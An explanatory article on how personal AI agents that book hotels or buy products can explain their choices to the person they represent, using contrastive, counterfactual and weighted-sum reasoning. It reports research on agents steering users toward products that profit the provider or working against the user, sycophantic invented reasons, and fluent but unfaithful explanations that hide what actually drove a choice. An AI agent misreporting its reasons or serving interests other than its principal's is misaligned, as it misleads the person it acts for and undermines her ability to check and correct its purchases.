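# Explaining why a personal AI agent chose one option over another to the person it represents

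## What is a personal AI agent asked to explain, and to whom?

A personal AI agent is an AI system that searches for options, compares them and sometimes buys or books one for a single person. That person is the agent's principal, a term from law and economics for someone whom another party represents. The company that builds or runs the agent is its provider. Most of these agents run on a large language model, which produces text and can also send searches, open web pages and fill in forms. When an agent recommends or pays for one hotel out of thirty, the principal can ask why it chose that hotel over the others. The agent nearly always answers, and the answer usually reads well, but it may not help the principal judge the choice, because a language model can write a sensible reason for almost any hotel.

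In *Agentic AI and consumers* (2026), the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) distinguishes agents from earlier assistants by their combined ability to work without constant supervision, pursue a goal, reason through several steps and act across different services. With a search engine or a chatbot, the user still has to decide and act. Someone who compares hotels herself knows which ones she looked at and why she rejected some, but if she delegates the comparison, she knows this only if the agent tells her.

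### One booking, from request to payment

Suppose a woman asks her agent to book a hotel in Edinburgh for two nights in March, at no more than £150 a night, near the station and quiet if possible. The agent first has to turn the request into criteria. The dates and the £150 limit are hard requirements, which rule out any option that fails to meet them. Nearness and quiet are preferences, and the agent needs a preference weight for each, meaning how much it counts relative to the others. She gave no weights, so the agent has to estimate them, perhaps from her files. *Et Tu, Brute?* (2026), a study of how personal agents handle economic decisions, reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all let users connect inboxes, calendars, financial accounts and purchase histories to their agents. An old email complaining about a noisy room could raise the weight on quiet without her knowing.

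The agent then searches a booking site, which returns 300 hotels, and reads the first 30 listings. Those 30 are the candidate set, the options the agent considers before choosing. It never considers the other 270. Twelve of the 30 meet the hard requirements. The agent cuts them to a shortlist of three and chooses a hotel at £138 over a guesthouse at £121. Along the way, the model may produce written reasoning, also called chain of thought, in which it works through the options before it answers. The listings may also contain cues, which are badges, phrases or framings that can sway a choice without changing the product, such as a "Travellers' favourite" badge. If the woman later asks why the agent chose the hotel, the model writes an after-the-fact explanation, a set of reasons produced after the choice was made.

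What happens then depends on how much authority she has given the agent. *Preference Is Not Permission* (2026), a study of automatic purchasing, ranks levels of authority from recommending, through shortlisting, filling a cart and starting checkout, to purchasing. One of its prompts tells the agent that the user has delegated the purchase and that stopping at a recommendation leaves the task undone. The level of authority also affects what she can do with an explanation. An agent that only recommends gives its reasons while the guesthouse is still available, and she can overrule it. If the agent has already paid, she gets the same reasons when she can only keep the booking or try to undo it.

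### What agents do for consumers in late 2026

Commercial agents can now carry out every step of such a booking, although most deployments stop for approval before paying. OpenAI's personal agent, dots, can schedule meetings and make travel arrangements, according to CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent*. On 13 November 2026, OpenAI added a way to pay, at first for US subscribers to its Pro plan (OpenAI, *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet*, 2026). By early December, the rollout had reached American Express cardholders on the cheaper Plus plan (Apetrei, *ChatGPT Wallet rolls out to more American Express cardholders*, 2026). Meta's Muse searches for products and prepares purchases for the user to approve.

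Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Wallet With Amex, Mastercard and Visa* (2026) describes how users approve each Wallet purchase. The user reviews the items, the total and the selected card, then approves with a check such as a fingerprint scan, and the approval creates a record of what the user authorised. This review shows the buyer what she is about to pay for, but it gives no reason for choosing it and doesn't include the guesthouse. OpenAI also expects people eventually to delegate whole purchases within limits on spending, category or time. Users would then no longer review each purchase beforehand, so they would lose the natural moment to ask why the agent chose it.

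People are more willing to let an agent compare prices than make payments. *Visa: Consumers, businesses grow in acceptance of AI agents*, in Chain Store Age, reports a Visa survey in which 58% of US consumers were comfortable with agents comparing prices and 38% with agents completing a purchase. Six in ten would not let an agent spend any amount without approval. In a Harris Poll of 2,065 US consumers, which Visa commissioned in May 2026, 23% trusted generative AI to handle payments for them. Forestell (2026), in *Your AI Just Bought You a Couch. Are You Okay with That?*, compares that with 61% when Visa secures the transaction. Forestell is Visa's chief product and strategy officer, and Visa sells that security, so the increase calls for more caution than the 23% figure.

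Fewer figures come from organizations with nothing to sell, and those figures measure broader AI use. *Half of Americans now use AI chatbots* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that 49% of the 5,119 US adults Pew Research Center surveyed in February 2026 used AI chatbots, but chatbot use is a poor measure of buying through an agent. *Tech companies want AI to shop for you* (Sataua, 2026) reports the newest survey on shopping, in which 72% of Americans told Bank of America that they did not plan to use AI for their holiday shopping, up from 49% a year earlier. Seventeen per cent planned to use it to compare prices or deals. The bank asked about intentions, so its survey does not show whether people are using AI less.

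Agents still make many mistakes. *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test* (Wahba, 2026) describes a test in which Visa sent 22 agents to buy a television, a laptop and a hair appliance, fifteen shopping trips each. Only 57% of the trips ended in a purchase that met the shopper's needs or at least a suitable suggestion. The article also cites an analysis by the consultancy Bain, which found that AI assistants account for less than 1% of retailers' web traffic. So the typical principal in late 2026 has an agent do some of the comparing but approves the purchase herself. This gives her less control than it seems to, because the agent did most of the deciding during a comparison she didn't watch.

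How much she should delegate to the agent depends on the purchase. *Who Are We Recommending To?* (2026), a paper on recommender systems in a web full of agents, bases this on how explicit the person's preferences are, how easily anyone can verify the outcome, and how much is at stake. It proposes letting the agent decide and pay alone when preferences are explicit, outcomes are verifiable and stakes are low. As any of these conditions weakens, the agent should instead narrow the options and let the person choose. Reordering printer ink meets all three conditions, and the buyer hardly needs reasons because it is easy to check whether the cartridge fits the printer. The Edinburgh hotel is an intermediate case. She cannot check whether it is quiet before she arrives, and a shortlist helps her only if she can tell why these three hotels are on it.

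### Decisions about a person and decisions for a person

Explainable AI is the field that tries to make the outputs of AI systems understandable to people. Its stock example is a loan applicant who wants to know why a bank's credit model turned them down. The bank made that decision about the applicant, for its own purposes and by its own criteria, and most legal rights to an explanation grew up around decisions of that kind. In the case of the Edinburgh booking, by contrast, the woman's own representative made a decision for her, by criteria that ought to be hers.

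The agent's choice is correct only if it serves what the principal wanted, and she is the authority on that. The bank's refusal, by contrast, can be correct by the bank's standard and still wreck the applicant's plans. A borrower can dispute a fact, such as an outdated income figure, but cannot tell the bank to give less weight to income, whereas a principal can tell her agent to give less weight to the station. Unlike the borrower, she therefore gets an explanation that describes her own wishes, which she can correct.

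A borrower and a principal also find different "what if" explanations useful. A borrower wants to know what to change about herself or her finances, such as paying off a card before applying again. The agent isn't assessing the principal's circumstances, and she wants to know how its choice depends on her instructions and on the options, for example whether it would have chosen the guesthouse if she hadn't mentioned noise or if the guesthouse had cost £20 less.

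It is also harder for her to know that she should ask. The borrower knows that the bank refused the loan, but the agent's user sees only a confirmed booking at a mediocre hotel, and has no reason to suspect that the guesthouse existed unless the agent mentions it. An agent that waits to be asked for an explanation will therefore often never be asked.

A bank has some defensible reasons to keep its model secret, since applicants could game the criteria and rivals could copy them. A personal agent has no comparable reason to keep its criteria secret from the person it represents, who gains nothing by gaming a search made on her behalf. The agent's provider might have a reason to do so if it earns more from some hotels than from others.

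Both situations can arise in a single transaction. If an agent shops for car insurance, each insurer makes a decision about the driver when it sets a price, and the agent makes a decision for the driver when it picks an insurer. The driver may want both explained and will have to ask different companies. People other than the principal also have an interest in the agent's reasons. The owner of the guesthouse that the agent passed over would like to know why, the provider's engineers want to find faults, and a card issuer in a dispute wants to know what the customer authorised. An engineer can use a long technical log that would be useless to a traveller with two minutes before her train.

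### What the principal needs the reasons for

She first needs the agent's reasons to check, before she approves the hotel, that it fits her request. She wants to compare the facts with what she asked for: £138 a night, six minutes' walk from the station, rooms at the back of the building. This check is worth making even when the agent is honestly trying to meet her request, because nearly half of the trips in Visa's test ended in nothing suitable.

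She may also need to correct the agent's misreading of what she wants. Wahba recounts that many agents in the Visa test misunderstood what the shopper wanted or did not know what to ask, such as whether the television had to work for gaming. A list of the chosen option's merits does not reveal such an error, because every merit on it may be real. She needs to see how the agent interpreted her request. If the explanation shows that the agent took "near the station" to mean within ten minutes' walk, she can reply that fifteen would have been fine, and the guesthouse, twelve minutes away, becomes an option again.

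Reasons can also help her spot a conflict of interest. The CMA warns in *Agentic AI and consumers* that agents may steer people towards products that are more profitable but suit them less, and that closer personalisation could make the steering harder to notice. This can happen without the provider planning it. In the experiments in *Et Tu, Brute?*, agents ranked options after reading a user's inbox and profile, and an agent could work against the user's interest even though its prompt told it to serve that interest. To guard against this, a principal needs to know whether anything besides her wishes influenced the choice.

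After payment, she may want to reverse or contest the purchase. With ChatGPT Wallet, the card's usual protections still apply to eligible disputes, such as OpenAI's example of a defective item, and the seller still controls returns. Suppose the "quiet" room faces a bar. If the hotel described the room falsely, her complaint is with the hotel; if the agent misread the listing, it is with the agent's provider. If the agent read the listing correctly but gave quiet very little weight, she may only need to change her instructions. She cannot tell which of these happened without a record of what the agent relied on.

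All of this assumes that she reads the reasons critically. A fluent explanation can also encourage over-reliance, where a person accepts an agent's choice when it is wrong or unsuitable.

### Contrastive, counterfactual, faithful and plausible explanations

A contrastive explanation answers the question "why this option rather than that one?" It has to cite a difference between the two options, and the relevant difference depends on the comparison. If you ask a colleague why she took the bus rather than the train, "the train drivers were on strike" answers the question, but "it gets me to work" doesn't, because the train does that too. If you ask instead why she took the bus rather than her car, the strike is irrelevant and the answer might be the price of parking.

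A counterfactual is a statement of what a chooser, such as the agent, would have chosen if something had been different. A shopper who bought the supermarket's own coffee may explain that she would have bought her usual brand if it had cost less than £5. An advantage of her explanation is that somebody could test it by waiting until the brand costs £4.80 and seeing what she buys.

A faithful explanation names what actually caused the choice. If a friend picks a restaurant because it came first in the search results and says so, the explanation is faithful, even though the reason is weak. A plausible explanation sounds right to the person who hears it, whether or not it is faithful. Another friend might pick the same restaurant for the same reason but explain the choice by saying that the reviews are excellent. This is true and everyone at the table accepts it, but the explanation is not faithful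 because the reviews played no part in the choice.

Faithfulness here means that an explanation accurately describes how the agent made its choice. The CMA uses the word in a different sense when it writes of the risk that an agent is not a "faithful servant", meaning that it does not act in its user's interest. An agent that picked a hotel for the commission and said so would be disloyal, but its explanation would be faithful. A loyal agent can choose well and still explain its choice inaccurately.

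### The cause of a choice and its justification

The restaurant case rests on a distinction between the cause of a choice and a justification for it, and so does much of the later evidence. The cause is whatever produced the choice. A justification is a consideration that makes the choice a good one, given what the principal wants. The two often coincide, and people who ask "why?" tend to expect both. But suppose the agent chose the Edinburgh hotel because of its "Travellers' favourite" badge, then explained the choice by citing the price, the six-minute walk and the quiet rooms. Each of these is true and matches something the woman asked for, so she has a sound justification, but she has not learned that the badge decided the choice.

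That may be enough for checking fit. She can open the listing, confirm the price and the walk, and approve the booking without caring how the agent chose it. It isn't enough for the other purposes, because a misread wish or a commercial bias may have produced the choice, and a good justification for the hotel can hide either. The badge also matters for her next trip, when a worse hotel may have it and the agent may choose that hotel and give equally fluent reasons. In a dispute, she could need to know both what the agent relied on and whether relying on it was reasonable given her request.

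She can check a justification herself against the listing and her own wishes. The cause is much harder to identify from the explanation, which could be identical whether the quiet rooms or the badge led to the choice. To find out, someone would have to remove the badge from the listing, leave everything else unchanged, and run the choice again, preferably many times.

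## What would a complete answer to "why this one and not that one?" contain?

A man who asks his agent why it chose a particular laptop probably has an alternative in mind, such as a cheaper machine or the one a colleague bought. The answer will help him only if it addresses that alternative. *Explainability Framework for Policy-Aware Autonomous Agents* (Merhout and Inclezan, 2026) quotes the psychologist Denis Hilton as saying that every "why" question "has an implicit *rather than* built into it".

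### Facts and foils

The philosopher Peter Lipton called what happened the "fact" and the alternative the "foil." *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2017), a survey of research on how people explain things to one another, adopts both terms. An answer that suits one foil may fail for another, as with the colleague who took the bus.

Lipton turned this into a rule, the Difference Condition, which Miller takes up in *Contrastive Explanation* (2018). To explain why P happened rather than Q, one must "cite a causal difference between P and not-Q", meaning a cause of P that has no counterpart in the history of Q not happening. A list of the chosen laptop's merits breaks this rule wherever the other laptop shares them.

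The rule also makes explaining easier. Miller imagines a program that sorts pictures of arthropods. It can explain why it labelled one a beetle rather than a spider by pointing to six legs instead of eight, without mentioning the eyes or wings. Without a specific alternative, it would have to go through every feature. Someone who asks only "why this laptop?" names no alternative, and Lipton showed that reading the question as "rather than any other outcome" would again require the explanation to give all the causes. The agent therefore has to ask which alternative the person means or guess it, perhaps from what the person would have expected.

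Researchers disagree about whether every why-question has a foil. Miller reports the view of Van Bouwel and Weber that some questions come from plain curiosity and call for an unbroken causal story. They also distinguish contrasts between two objects from contrasts between two times. A principal could ask why the agent recommended laptop A and not laptop B, or why it recommended A on Monday and B on Thursday. A price cut might explain the change, or the model may simply give different answers on different runs.

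Merhout and Inclezan built a program that answers "why this and not that?" questions about hospital rotas. When asked why a nurse called Howard did not have the day shift on 8 February, the program assigns him that shift, recalculates the rota and reports which rule the new rota breaks. Here, a colleague called Yanni would lose her preferred shift. The program adds that other rotas with Howard on the day shift might break different rules instead. Five of the 12 people who read this explanation wanted more information, and one thought it should list all the reasons. A short answer about one alternative can therefore leave a reader wondering what else would have changed.

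### Splitting a lead into its parts

Choosing between products usually means trading several attributes against each other, and the difference between fact and foil is then a matter of amounts. The simplest model of such a choice is the weighted sum. Each option gets a score between 0 and 1 on each attribute, each attribute gets a preference weight, and the weights add up to 1. An option's total is the sum of its scores multiplied by their weights. The lead of option A over option B then splits neatly by attribute:

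lead of A over B = sum over all attributes of weight × (A's score − B's score)

*Explaining and Refining Decision-Theoretic Choices* (Klein, 1987) proposed a program that would justify a decision-theoretic model's choices to the user and let the user change the model if the justification was unconvincing. Klein contrasted explicit models of choice, which represent the factors behind a decision, with implicit ones, where the reasons are hidden in the code or in the programmer's head. *Multiple Criteria Decision Making Under XORness* (Hocine, 2026) quotes the decision analysts Belton and Stewart, who favour adding up weighted scores because people from many backgrounds find this method easier to understand than any other.

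A language model can pick a laptop without calculating a weighted sum. The weighted sum is still a useful standard because it shows what an answer must include for the person to judge the comparison.

Suppose the man told his agent that he wanted a laptop for work, mostly spreadsheets, and cared most about price, then battery life, then lightness, with warranty last. The agent turned these priorities into weights and compared two laptops. A high price score means a cheap laptop.

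| Attribute | Weight | Laptop A | Laptop B | Contribution to A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.8 | −0.12 |
| Battery | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.5 | +0.12 |
| Lightness | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.6 | +0.02 |
| Warranty | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Total | 1.0 | 0.67 | 0.65 | +0.02 |

The agent recommends A and explains that it has the better battery. This would give the man the wrong idea of how the two options compare, because A's better battery only offsets B's lower price, and A wins because it is slightly lighter. Yet the explanation is true, matches something he asked for, and satisfies the Difference Condition, since B's battery is much worse.

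*Explaining Results of Multi-Criteria Decision Making* (Erwig and Kumar, 2022) describes a method that catches this. It adds up what the winner loses on the attributes where it is worse, calls the total the barrier, and looks for the smallest set of advantages that outweighs it. In the paper's example, a BMW beats a Honda by 0.95 to 0.89 even though the Honda is cheaper and uses less fuel. The BMW loses 0.04 on those two attributes and gains 0.07 from its better safety rating, so safety alone explains the result and comfort can be left out. For the laptops, the barrier is the 0.12 that A loses on price. Battery gains exactly 0.12, which is not enough, so the shortest sufficient explanation has to name both battery and lightness but can skip warranty. *Explaining robust additive utility models by sequences of preference swaps* (2015) points out that in a model that adds up attributes, any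 attribute on which two options are equal drops out of the comparison.

### How close the choice was

Even "battery and lightness" leaves out that A won by only 0.02 on a scale that runs to 1. The man needs to know this because the agent estimated the weights. Each 0.01 of weight moved from battery to price cuts A's lead by 0.007, because A's advantage on battery then counts for less and its disadvantage on price counts for more. The choice flips once the weight on price exceeds about 0.43, just above the 0.40 that the agent assumed. Saying that price matters most is too imprecise to distinguish between those two weights.

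The weight on price at which B wins depends on which other factor loses weight. It has to reach 0.45 if the extra weight comes from lightness, and about 0.47 if it comes from warranty. A change in the laptops themselves could also matter. For example, B would tie if its price score rose from 0.8 to 0.85. The most useful counterfactual for the man is the nearest one, which is that he should buy B if price matters slightly more to him than the agent supposed.

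Professional analysts routinely make this check. The UK Government Analysis Function's *An Introductory Guide to Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis (MCDA)* (2024) lists sensitivity analysis, which tests how much the result depends on the inputs, among the final steps of any MCDA.

Scores can also mislead, because a laptop's price score, unlike its price, depends on the other laptops being compared. Erwig and Kumar score price by dividing the lowest price among the options by each option's price. With a $22,000 Toyota as the lowest-priced car, the $25,000 Honda scores 0.88 and the $27,000 BMW scores 0.81. Adding an $11,000 car would lower those scores to 0.44 and 0.41 and halve the gap between them, even though neither car's price had changed. An agent that reports scores should therefore also give the prices and battery hours behind them.

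### The laptop that dropped out earlier

The agent had also found laptop C, which scores 0.9 on price, 0.8 on battery, 0.8 on lightness and 0.6 on warranty, for a total of 0.82. C beats A by 0.15, more than seven times A's lead over B. C is at least as good as B on every attribute, so no set of weights could put B ahead. A would overtake C only if the man cared mostly about battery life. If he shifted weight from price to battery, the battery weight would have to rise above 0.6 and the price weight fall below 0.1.

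The agent dropped C before comparing anything. Because the man mentioned spreadsheets, it assumed that he needed a screen of at least 15 inches, and C has a 14-inch screen. He never asked for a large screen and plugs his laptop into a monitor at work.

No comparison of A with B can reveal this error. The agent could set out every weight, score and flipping point correctly, and the man would still buy a laptop that suits him much less than one the agent had already found. If someone asks about C, Lipton's rule points to the screen requirement, which A passed and C failed. But the man cannot name C as a foil unless the agent mentions it first.

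### Seven parts of a recommendation

Hallak, Ziser and Chechik (2026), in *Can LLMs Give Good Product Advice?*, offer a framework for finding errors of this kind. They divide a piece of advice into seven parts, and each part needs different evidence. Applied to the laptops, it looks like this:

| Part of the advice | In the laptop example | What to check it against |
|---|---|---|
| Facts from the request | Laptop for work, mostly spreadsheets; price matters most | The man's own words |
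| Added beliefs | Spreadsheets need a large screen | Whether his words support it; if unclear, ask him |
| Hard requirements | Screen of at least 15 inches | What he said he must have |
| Preferences | Weights of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 | His priorities, so far as he has settled them |
| Candidates | A, B and C | The agent's search record and a fresh search |
| Filtered candidates | A and B | The specifications of the options it kept and dropped |
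| Ranking | A ahead of B by 0.02 | Product data, weights and arithmetic |

Hallak and colleagues list 19 ways for advice to go wrong across these parts. Their running example is a parent who wants a car with six seats for at most $20,000, will accept an SUV or a minivan, and prefers low running costs. An agent might note the six seats correctly and then search for cars with at least five. It might turn "SUV or minivan" into "SUV only", or treat all-wheel drive as compulsory because the parent mentioned harsh winters, though that remark justifies at most a question. Later, it might invent a car that doesn't exist, keep one that breaks a requirement, drop one that meets them all, or recommend a car despite giving reasons against it in its own explanation. If no car on the market meets every requirement, it might fail to say so.

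Knowing where an error arose matters because different errors need different fixes. In the laptop case, the agent went wrong when it treated its own belief as a hard requirement. It then correctly applied the 15-inch rule by dropping C, a 14-inch laptop, and correctly ranked A above B. Asking it to compare A and B again would change nothing, but removing the screen requirement would bring C back and fix the error.

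The framework covers only what a model writes, and a model may weigh options that it never mentions. Hallak and colleagues warn that asking a model to fill in all seven parts can also change its recommendation. Automatic checking is still at an early stage. The team compared simple word-matching checks with an AI reviewer's judgements on 140 car recommendations. The two agreed 69.6% of the time on whether the model had omitted something from the request, but only 35.8% of the time on whether it had added something unsupported, partly because the checks flagged paraphrases as unsupported.

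### Where options are lost

Experiments in the same paper show that an option can be dropped at more than one stage. The researchers took requests for advice from Reddit and collected the products that other users had named in reply. They then had Llama-70B, an open model from Meta, list up to 40 candidates for each request. For 23% of car requests and 43% of headphone requests, the list contained none of those products. When the list included at least one, the model chose such a product only 26.5% of the time for cars and 39.3% for headphones.

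These figures mean that "why not that one?" can have two different answers. Either the model never considered the option, or it considered the option and preferred another. If an explanation covers only the finalists, the principal cannot tell which happened. The figures don't measure bad advice, because Reddit users recommend poor products too and several cars may suit the same person.

Another experiment tested whether models would still prefer their own choice when they saw it next to an alternative. Six models each gave three recommendations per request for 150 car requests. The researchers had already picked a car from the Reddit replies to each request. When a model recommended a different car, it compared the two in a fresh session, without knowing which was its own, and then again with the order reversed. The models preferred the Reddit car in both orders in 1.9% to 6.5% of trials.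 In the same test with laptops, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.8, commercial models from the spring of 2026, preferred the Reddit laptop in both orders in 11.0% and 10.2% of trials, respectively.

A preference that survives the reversal suggests that the model had not settled "this rather than that" when it made its first recommendation, although it doesn't show that the alternative was better. Llama-8B, the smallest model, had a more basic problem. In 94 of 367 trials it chose whichever car came first, both times, and so contradicted itself when the order changed. In those trials the true answer to "why this car and not that one?" is that it was at the top. (Order also affects agents that shop on real-looking sites, as later experiments show.)

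To test whether the principal's request decides between two options, the researchers gave four models pairs of cars with either the real request or somebody else's. GPT-5.4 chose the car named on Reddit in 45.7% of cases with the real request and 15.4% with the wrong one, so the request clearly mattered. But nearly all of the difference came from the models declining to choose either car when the request didn't fit. Switches from one car to the other accounted for between 0 and 4.3 percentage points, which could be chance. The wrong request often called for another type of vehicle, so this was a weak test of fine preferences. It leaves open whether the wishes a model cites decided its choice between two suitable cars.

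A good choice also doesn't prove that the agent chose for good reasons. In one test, models read a user's request and chose among five cars, one named by the community and four popular distractors. They picked the community's car in 57% to 63% of cases, but a rule that ignored the request and always took the least popular car would have picked it in 86%. We can't tell from the score alone whether the models attended to the user's needs or used this shortcut.

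### Which parts somebody can check

Product facts are only sometimes the easiest part to check. Hallak and colleagues took 149 car requests that specified a drivetrain or transmission, such as four-wheel drive or an automatic gearbox. They collected three answers to each request from each of seven models, 3,129 in all, and compared the recommended cars with government fuel-economy records and manufacturers' specifications. They confirmed that the car met the requirement in 356 answers and broke it in 34. Half of the 34 came from one small model, Mistral-14B, and none came from GPT or Claude. The other 2,739 answers remained unresolved or fell into separate groups, such as answers that disclosed a trade-off.

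So the researchers reached a clear verdict on about one answer in eight. The 34 conflicts are a minimum, and the zeros for GPT and Claude do not mean that those models made no mistakes. A major reason for so few clear verdicts is that many car names are too vague to check, because the same model can come with two-wheel or four-wheel drive depending on the year, the version and the country. In a parallel audit of requests for wired, wireless or Bluetooth headphones, the researchers could confirm the connection in 795 of 924 answers and found no conflicts. To make its reasons checkable, an agent should name the exact version of a product, including the year where it matters.

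The principal can check the agent's reading of his request more easily than its list of candidates, because he can compare the reading with what he wrote. If the explanation lists a 15-inch screen as a requirement and marks it as the agent's own assumption, he can see in seconds that he never mentioned one. To check the candidates, he needs to see the options the agent dropped as well as those it kept, and he may have to run a search himself to find what it missed.

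His preferences can't be checked against an outside standard. Hallak and colleagues give the example of someone who asks for a "large and cheap" car without saying how much space is worth to them. One adviser may suggest a roomy car and another a smaller, cheaper one, and neither is wrong. In the Government Analysis Function's guide, experts supply evidence on how each option performs, and the people responsible for the decision supply the preferences. An agent's explanation should also separate evidence from preferences, so that the man knows to look up the battery life and to ask himself how much he cares about it.

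For the laptops, a complete answer could fit in a short paragraph: "I considered three laptops. I dropped C because its screen is 14 inches and I assumed you need 15 for spreadsheets, though you didn't say so. If 14 is enough, C is clearly the best choice and also the cheapest. A and B are nearly tied. A has much longer battery life and is a little lighter, while B costs less. I put A first, but if price matters even slightly more to you than I guessed, B is the better choice." With the product names, prices and battery hours filled in, he could check nearly all of this, but not whether these considerations really produced the choice.

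### When the weighted sum does not fit

That answer assumes that the man has definite weights for the agent to estimate, and he may not. Price might count for 0.4 or 0.5 in his mind, and he cannot say which. Hocine describes such a weight as a set of values of which exactly one is right, and allows that the person may not know which one or that there may be nothing definite to know. At a price weight of 0.4, A beats B by 0.02. At 0.5, with the difference taken from battery, B beats A by 0.05. Averaging the two weights would put B ahead by 0.015, a misleadingly precise result. Hocine's method instead keeps both values to the end, so the agent would tell the man that the choice between A and B depends on how much price matters to him, which he hasn't decided. C wins at both weights, so the agent can recommend it despite his uncertainty.

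Hocine quotes the systems scientist George Klir's warning that when people alter a problem to fit their method, they solve a different problem, often without saying so, and leave the impression that they solved the original. An agent does this when it turns "cheap, but I want it to last the day" into four decimal numbers and then explains its choice by citing those numbers.

The sum also requires that the value of one attribute not depend on the others. Analysts call this condition preferential independence, and Morton's *Multiattribute value elicitation* treats it as critical to the whole approach. A choice between laptops can easily break this condition. If the battery runs out by lunchtime, the owner has to carry a charger, so a light machine loses much of its appeal, and it makes no sense to ask how much lightness contributed on its own.

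*Cautious Learning of Multiattribute Preferences* (2022) gives a starker example. Three features are worth 1, 2 and 3 points separately, but an option with all three gets a 10-point penalty. Adding up the features gives 6 points, but the option's real value is −4, which is worse than having none of them. The paper's model accounts for this by adding one term for the harmful combination. An explanation can likewise present the combination as a single reason: "Each of these is fine, but you wouldn't want them together."

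The weighted sum also assumes that enough of one good thing makes up for a lack of another, so a low enough price can compensate for a keyboard that hurts the man's wrists. The Government Analysis Function's guide suggests setting minimum levels that eliminate such options before scoring, but warns against making them stricter than necessary, a risk the agent's 15-inch rule illustrates. The guide also mentions outranking methods, which are designed for cases where strength on one criterion cannot offset weakness on another. These methods rank the options without giving them total scores, so an agent that uses them cannot say by how much an option won.

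Sometimes a person's preferences don't rank two options. Suppose the man has no preference between laptop A and a worse machine from a company that treats its workers better. If the two were exactly tied, taking £5 off the price of A should make him prefer it, yet he may still have no preference. The laptops are then unranked rather than equal. A weighted sum cannot express this, because any two totals are either equal or one is larger. The paper on preference swaps uses partial orders, in which a pair of options can remain unranked, and an agent that did the same could tell him that his stated wishes don't favour either laptop. If it has to buy one anyway, the honest reason to give is whatever decided the choice, such as an earlier delivery date.

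## How can an agent produce its reasons?

An agent can report its weights, the options it dropped and the change that would have flipped its choice only if its design makes this information available. Developers have seven main methods for producing reasons, and many systems combine several. For the principal, the most important difference between the methods is whether the explanation records how the agent chose or only what a model can write about the choice afterwards.

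### Asking the model after the choice

The simplest method is to generate an explanation only when someone asks for one. The provider's software sends the question and the conversation so far to the language model, which writes an answer. The model works from the request, the listings and the choice, much like a stranger defending the decision from the same records. This method requires one more call to the model and guarantees nothing about the answer, including whether its facts are true.

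A language model may give a false reason when a question rests on a false premise. *Constraint Reasoning and Large Language Models Join Forces* (2026) gives an example from university course planning. When asked why Programming Fundamentals was not in semester 3, a language model replied that putting it there would break the timing of prerequisites. The course could have gone there, but the model assumed it couldn't and supplied a reason. The paper attributes this to sycophancy, the reluctance of language models to contradict the user. Similarly, a traveller who asks her agent why a guesthouse was unsuitable may get a reason even if the guesthouse would have suited her.

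*Trustworthy Recommendation in the Era of Large Language Models* (Wang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) reviews more than 200 studies and warns that explanations can be inaccurate yet persuasive. Developers often train models on a user's data so that the explanations feel personal. Wang and colleagues point out that this can lead a model to stress a product's good points and play down the bad ones. The explanation may then be misleading even if every statement in it is true.

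### Reasoning in writing before the choice

A developer can instead have the model write its reasoning before it chooses. A language model produces each word from all the text before it, so reasoning written first becomes part of the input to the choice and can change it, which an explanation written after the choice cannot do. For this reason, Wang and colleagues classify written reasoning as a way to inspect the recommender itself, separate from explanations written for users.

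The developer gets a record of the text that preceded the choice. That text could have influenced the choice but didn't necessarily. The model may rely on a badge it never mentions or list considerations that don't affect its choice, and later experiments measure how often this happens.

Starting an agent's reasoning from correct facts doesn't necessarily improve its choice. Hallak and colleagues began Llama-70B's written analysis with sentences copied from the user's request. Over 400 car requests, the model's picks matched a car named on Reddit 22.0% of the time, compared with 22.9% without the copied sentences. Matching Reddit is a poor measure of good advice, but the result gives no sign that the correct facts helped. The model was also free to rewrite the list of copied sentences. Written reasoning takes longer to generate than a bare answer, and a traveller in a hurry may not want to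 read it.

### Calculating the choice from explicit weights

In the first two methods, the language model chooses. A developer can instead use the model only to prepare the numbers and make the choice by arithmetic. In *LISTEN to Your Preferences*, Jovine, Ye and colleagues (2025) built such a system, LISTEN-U, and tested it on flights, headphones and exam timetables.

The user describes what she wants in ordinary language, such as a direct flight on any airline. The language model turns this into a weight for each attribute. A program calculates every option's weighted sum and selects the one with the highest. The model then receives the selected option's real price and full description, criticises the choice and revises the weights. The program scores every option again, and the cycle repeats for a fixed number of rounds.

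When an agent chooses by a weighted sum, the calculation itself explains the choice. Anyone with the final weights and the product data can repeat it and get the same winner. They can also work out how much each attribute contributed to the winner's lead, or try a different weight.

This guarantee covers only what happens after the model supplies the numbers. If the model turns a guess into a requirement, as with the laptop's 15-inch screen, the program still applies it. The model can also misread the products. In another test, Hallak and colleagues gave models a shopping query and four product titles, one that people had labeled an exact match and three they had labeled irrelevant. Claude picked the match 73.6% of the time and GPT-5 70.2%, compared with 25% for random guessing. Shortened titles, wrong labels and unusable answers may account for some of the misses, and newer models have since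 replaced both. But an agent that fills in its table by reading listings can still enter the battery life of the wrong version of a laptop, and the calculation will look just as exact.

The revision step leaves another gap in the explanation. LISTEN-U doesn't score free text, but the model reads the winner's description before it adjusts the weights. A "Travellers' favourite" badge could lead it to raise the weight of whatever that hotel scores well on, and the final calculation would show the new weight but not the badge.

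Explicit weights can also reduce accuracy. LISTEN-U beat the other methods when a person's own ranking fitted a weighted sum, but could do worse than them when it didn't. Jovine and colleagues also tested LISTEN-T, in which the model picks a favourite from each of several random batches and then a winner among the favourites. LISTEN-T performed more consistently across tasks, but produces no weights to show the user.

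### Agents built from beliefs, desires and intentions

Some agents contain their reasons as part of the program. A belief-desire-intention (BDI) agent, for example, stores its beliefs, its goals and the plan it is following. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (Winikoff, 2026) presents an algorithm that extracts an answer to "why this instead of that?" from such an agent.

In the example, an agent has the goal of getting coffee. The kitchen has free but poor coffee and requires a staff card, either the agent's own or a colleague's. Ann, a colleague, has better coffee, which is also free and is available if she is in her office. A shop sells good but expensive coffee. The program stores these options as a tree, with the goal at the top, the ways of reaching it below, and single actions at the bottom. The agent can take some branches only if certain conditions hold, such as "Ann is in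 her office".

Suppose the agent fetches its own card when a colleague's card is also available, Ann is out and the agent has money. To explain the action without an alternative in mind, the algorithm collects the goals above it in the tree, the conditions that allowed it or ruled out other branches, and preferences between the branches that were open. It finds six factors:

- The agent wants kitchen coffee.
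- It has its own card.
- A staff card is available.
- Ann is not in her office.
- It prefers its own card to a colleague's.
- It prefers kitchen coffee to shop coffee.

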